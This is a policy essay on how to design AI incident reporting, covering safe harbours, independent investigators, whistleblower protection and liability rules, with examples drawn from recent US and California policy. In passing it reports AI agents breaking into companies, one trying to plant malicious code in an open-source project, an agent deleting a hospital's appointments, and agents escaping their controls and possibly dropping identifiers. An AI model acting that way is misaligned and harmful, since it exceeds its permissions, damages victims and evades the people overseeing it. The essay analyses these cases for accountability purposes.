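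The FAA's promise is harder to copy. A pilot who makes a mistake mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear by itself. An AI company fears lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price, and no regulator can protect it from all three. It is also much easier to keep one pilot anonymous among several hundred thousand than one company among six leading developers.

The people who report AI incidents also have different interests from pilots. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas a developer's staff are usually not at risk when a hospital's appointments disappear. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish an investigation, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model twice. Investigators of AI incidents would have to publish early findings within weeks and correct them later.

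### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief followed a summer in which agents broke into several companies and one tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. GovAI recommends that:

1. developers have to report near misses
2. the duty covers what models do during training, testing and internal use
3. independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
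4. people can trace an agent more reliably to whoever is responsible for it
5. the law specifies which data developers must preserve
6. governments try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports
7. developers plan how to fix failures, someone checks that they do, and the lessons reach the rest of the industry

The first two would fill the gap that left the Hugging Face breach below California's threshold. The fourth would help victims like Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. An agent could include an identifier in every request it sends to a website, which a victim could use to look up whom to call. But an agent that has escaped its controls might drop the identifier, so the developer should also record every outside address its agents contact. Investigators could then match the developer's records with the victim's.

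The data that companies preserve affects every later step. In the hospital case, investigators would need the agent's commands, the version of the model, its permissions that day, and the messages about changing those permissions. A law that covered only the model's output would miss the messages, but requiring companies to keep everything would mean storing a great many private conversations with ordinary users. The rule should therefore probably be stricter for tests and internal use than for customers' chats.

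The seventh recommendation may be the easiest to neglect, because a company can write an excellent report without fixing the problem. After 60 days, a regulator could ask the company to show that its agents can no longer delete appointments, and test the fix itself. If the fix works, other developers of booking agents should hear about it, without the hospital's name.

GovAI calls for safe harbours only as a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how much more AI companies would disclose. The pilot could compare reports from before and during the trial, looking for shorter delays, more detail about earlier warnings, and more fixes that pass a test. A rise in the number of reports would be weaker evidence, since companies might send in trivial ones to get protection.

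### Starting narrow without waiting for harm

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice on AI policy. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends starting with a narrow definition of what to report and adjusting it over time. It also recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) had already used other industries' experience to argue for a mixed system.

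A definition can start narrow and still include the near misses that GovAI wants covered. For example, LawAI proposed that California require developers to report a narrow list of observable events, whether or not anyone got hurt. The state could add events as it learned which ones mattered.

Users' reports would also help an agency check what developers tell it. If the hospital reports that 4,000 appointments vanished on a Tuesday, and the developer reports "a small number of records" or nothing at all, the agency can see the discrepancy. Bommasani and colleagues add that existing regulators can learn from reports where their present powers are enough and where they need new ones. A health regulator, for example, might already be able to act on the hospital case without an AI law.

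### Washington's change of approach

In October the Super Intelligence Force was still threatening developers, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as Stan reported. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration was also relying on legal liability to make AI companies take safety seriously.

The task force suggested nearly the opposite at a closed White House meeting on 12 November. Its officials urged agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report serious incidents. They argued that the old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. This account comes from an unnamed official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an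 article on a Chinese financial news site. The task force doesn't seem to have published the recommendation.

The administration's public statement had a different emphasis. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that the group discussed letting banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Those organisations are mostly victims, and protecting a bank that reports a break-in by an AI agent is much less controversial than protecting the company whose agent broke in.

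A White House memo of 7 December tells agencies to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing", according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to do so and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026).

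A company's lawyer would probably still advise caution. The memo concerns cyber threats, so a report about an agent that broke into Hugging Face might be covered, but one about a false murder tip probably wouldn't. Federal agencies also can't stop state attorneys general or victims from suing. The federal promise may not last either. The administration went from threats to leniency in a month and could change its mind again. The Federal Trade Commission's chair attended the November meeting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, while the commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

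A promise in a statute would be more reliable, but it could still expire. The existing protection for companies that share cyber threat data lasts only until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said after the agents' escapes that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient", and called for compulsory reporting with the power to investigate serious incidents. Senators from both parties want to go further and make developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for their misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If Congress did that while agencies offered leniency, companies would find it even harder to predict the consequences of reporting an incident.

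### Who should investigate?

The developer has to start the investigation, because it has the logs and can shut the agent down within minutes. But it also chooses which logs to look at and which findings to publish. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach was unusually frank about missed warnings, but outsiders still mostly had to take the company's word for what happened internally.

A regulator can demand documents and doesn't need the company's permission to publish. But engineers may say very little to an agency that can fine their employer. A government body may also come under political pressure. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Investigators in that position might find it awkward to criticise a company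 the president had just praised.

An independent board modelled on the NTSB would avoid some of these problems, since it could collect evidence without deciding on punishment. It would need a legal right of access to companies' logs and staff, and enough money to compete for people who understand how companies train models. No such board for AI seems to exist yet, and the next serious incident could easily happen before one is set up.

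AI companies can already have outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors can confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR, one of the groups that later examined the Hugging Face breach, access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning, which companies often keep secret. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety claims.

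In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR (2026) stated these terms at the top of its report, but readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes. A fairer arrangement would give the company a short time, perhaps two weeks, to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but no say over the conclusions. The assessors would mark each removal in the report.

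Testers may also get too little access. Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Transformer adds that a company doesn't have to listen to such testers' findings. A company can presumably also choose not to invite an assessor back, which gives the assessor a reason to soften its criticism.

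Who investigates should probably depend on how serious the case is. If an agent reads a file it shouldn't have and the company notices the same day, the company can investigate and report the result. If an agent deletes a hospital's appointments, outside assessors should check the company's account. If an agent injures people or spreads to computers that nobody controls, an independent body with the power to demand evidence should lead. Until such a body exists, a regulator could appoint the assessors and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so that the company under investigation doesn't choose them.

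### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before any investigator does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain staff for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send each person who files one a monthly update on the investigation.

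The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably wouldn't cover the engineer who asked for a change to the hospital agent's permissions, both because permissions aren't usually a safety team's job and because 4,000 lost appointments aren't a catastrophe. It wouldn't cover a contractor either.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss a broader approach, in which the law would protect people who report risks in good faith even if the company hasn't broken any law. Little of what AI companies do is regulated, so an employee may have a serious worry without being able to name a rule that was broken. The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people but still ties protection to rules. Since August 2026, it has protected employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act.

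Legal protection usually comes after an employee has already been punished for speaking up. Someone who loses their job may have to sue and wait years for the result. The fear of losing money can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

A reporting channel modelled on NASA's could help people who don't want to accuse anyone. An engineer could tell a neutral body, "Our test agents have permissions they don't need, and requests to remove them wait until after launch." The body could combine this with similar reports and warn every developer about the problem without naming the company. It would have to word the warning carefully, since only a few people may have known about a particular agent and details could reveal who reported it.

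### Does protection reward negligence?

The usual objection to safe harbours is that they let careless companies escape penalties. If reporting a problem cancels the fine, a manager can postpone the fix until after the launch and report the problem only if something goes wrong. A competitor that fixed the same problem promptly would have paid for the extra work and got no benefit from it.

Supporters reply that a safe harbour can exclude the worst conduct. *Liability for misuse of models* describes Dean Ball's proposal to protect developers certified by private bodies from civil claims when other people misuse their models. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would protect only companies that published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing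 a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

The weakness of this reply is that a company most wants to leave out the facts that prove recklessness. It might lose its protection because the manager decided to wait, so its report might mention the permission and leave out the engineer's request. A rule against using the report as evidence would be better here, because the company could be honest without supplying evidence against itself. Investigators could still prove recklessness from emails and testimony. The rule would also need a penalty for leaving out important facts.

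Both proposals would also limit what victims can recover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes such immunity as a "carrot" that companies receive in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure. But in the hospital case, the hospital would be paying for disclosure to the public. There is little reason to ask the victim to fund the reporting system, since a safe harbour can reduce the state's fines and still let the hospital claim its $2 million.

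Victims' claims would still discourage candour, but perhaps less if the hospital didn't have to prove fault. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would get compensation without proving that the model was defective. If lawmakers applied the same rule to smaller harms, the company would owe the $2 million whether or not its manager had ignored a warning, so admitting the warning would cost it less.

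Strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). The model bill would make a developer that releases a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions, so some developers might keep their weights private. A company would still have a reason to hide an incident that nobody had traced to it.

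Lawmakers could make the protection depend on repairs as well as paperwork. The hospital agent's developer would pay a reduced fine for the first incident it reported if it removed the permission by an agreed date and let someone test the result. If the agent deleted another hospital's appointments in September because nobody had removed the permission, the company would pay the full fine for both incidents.
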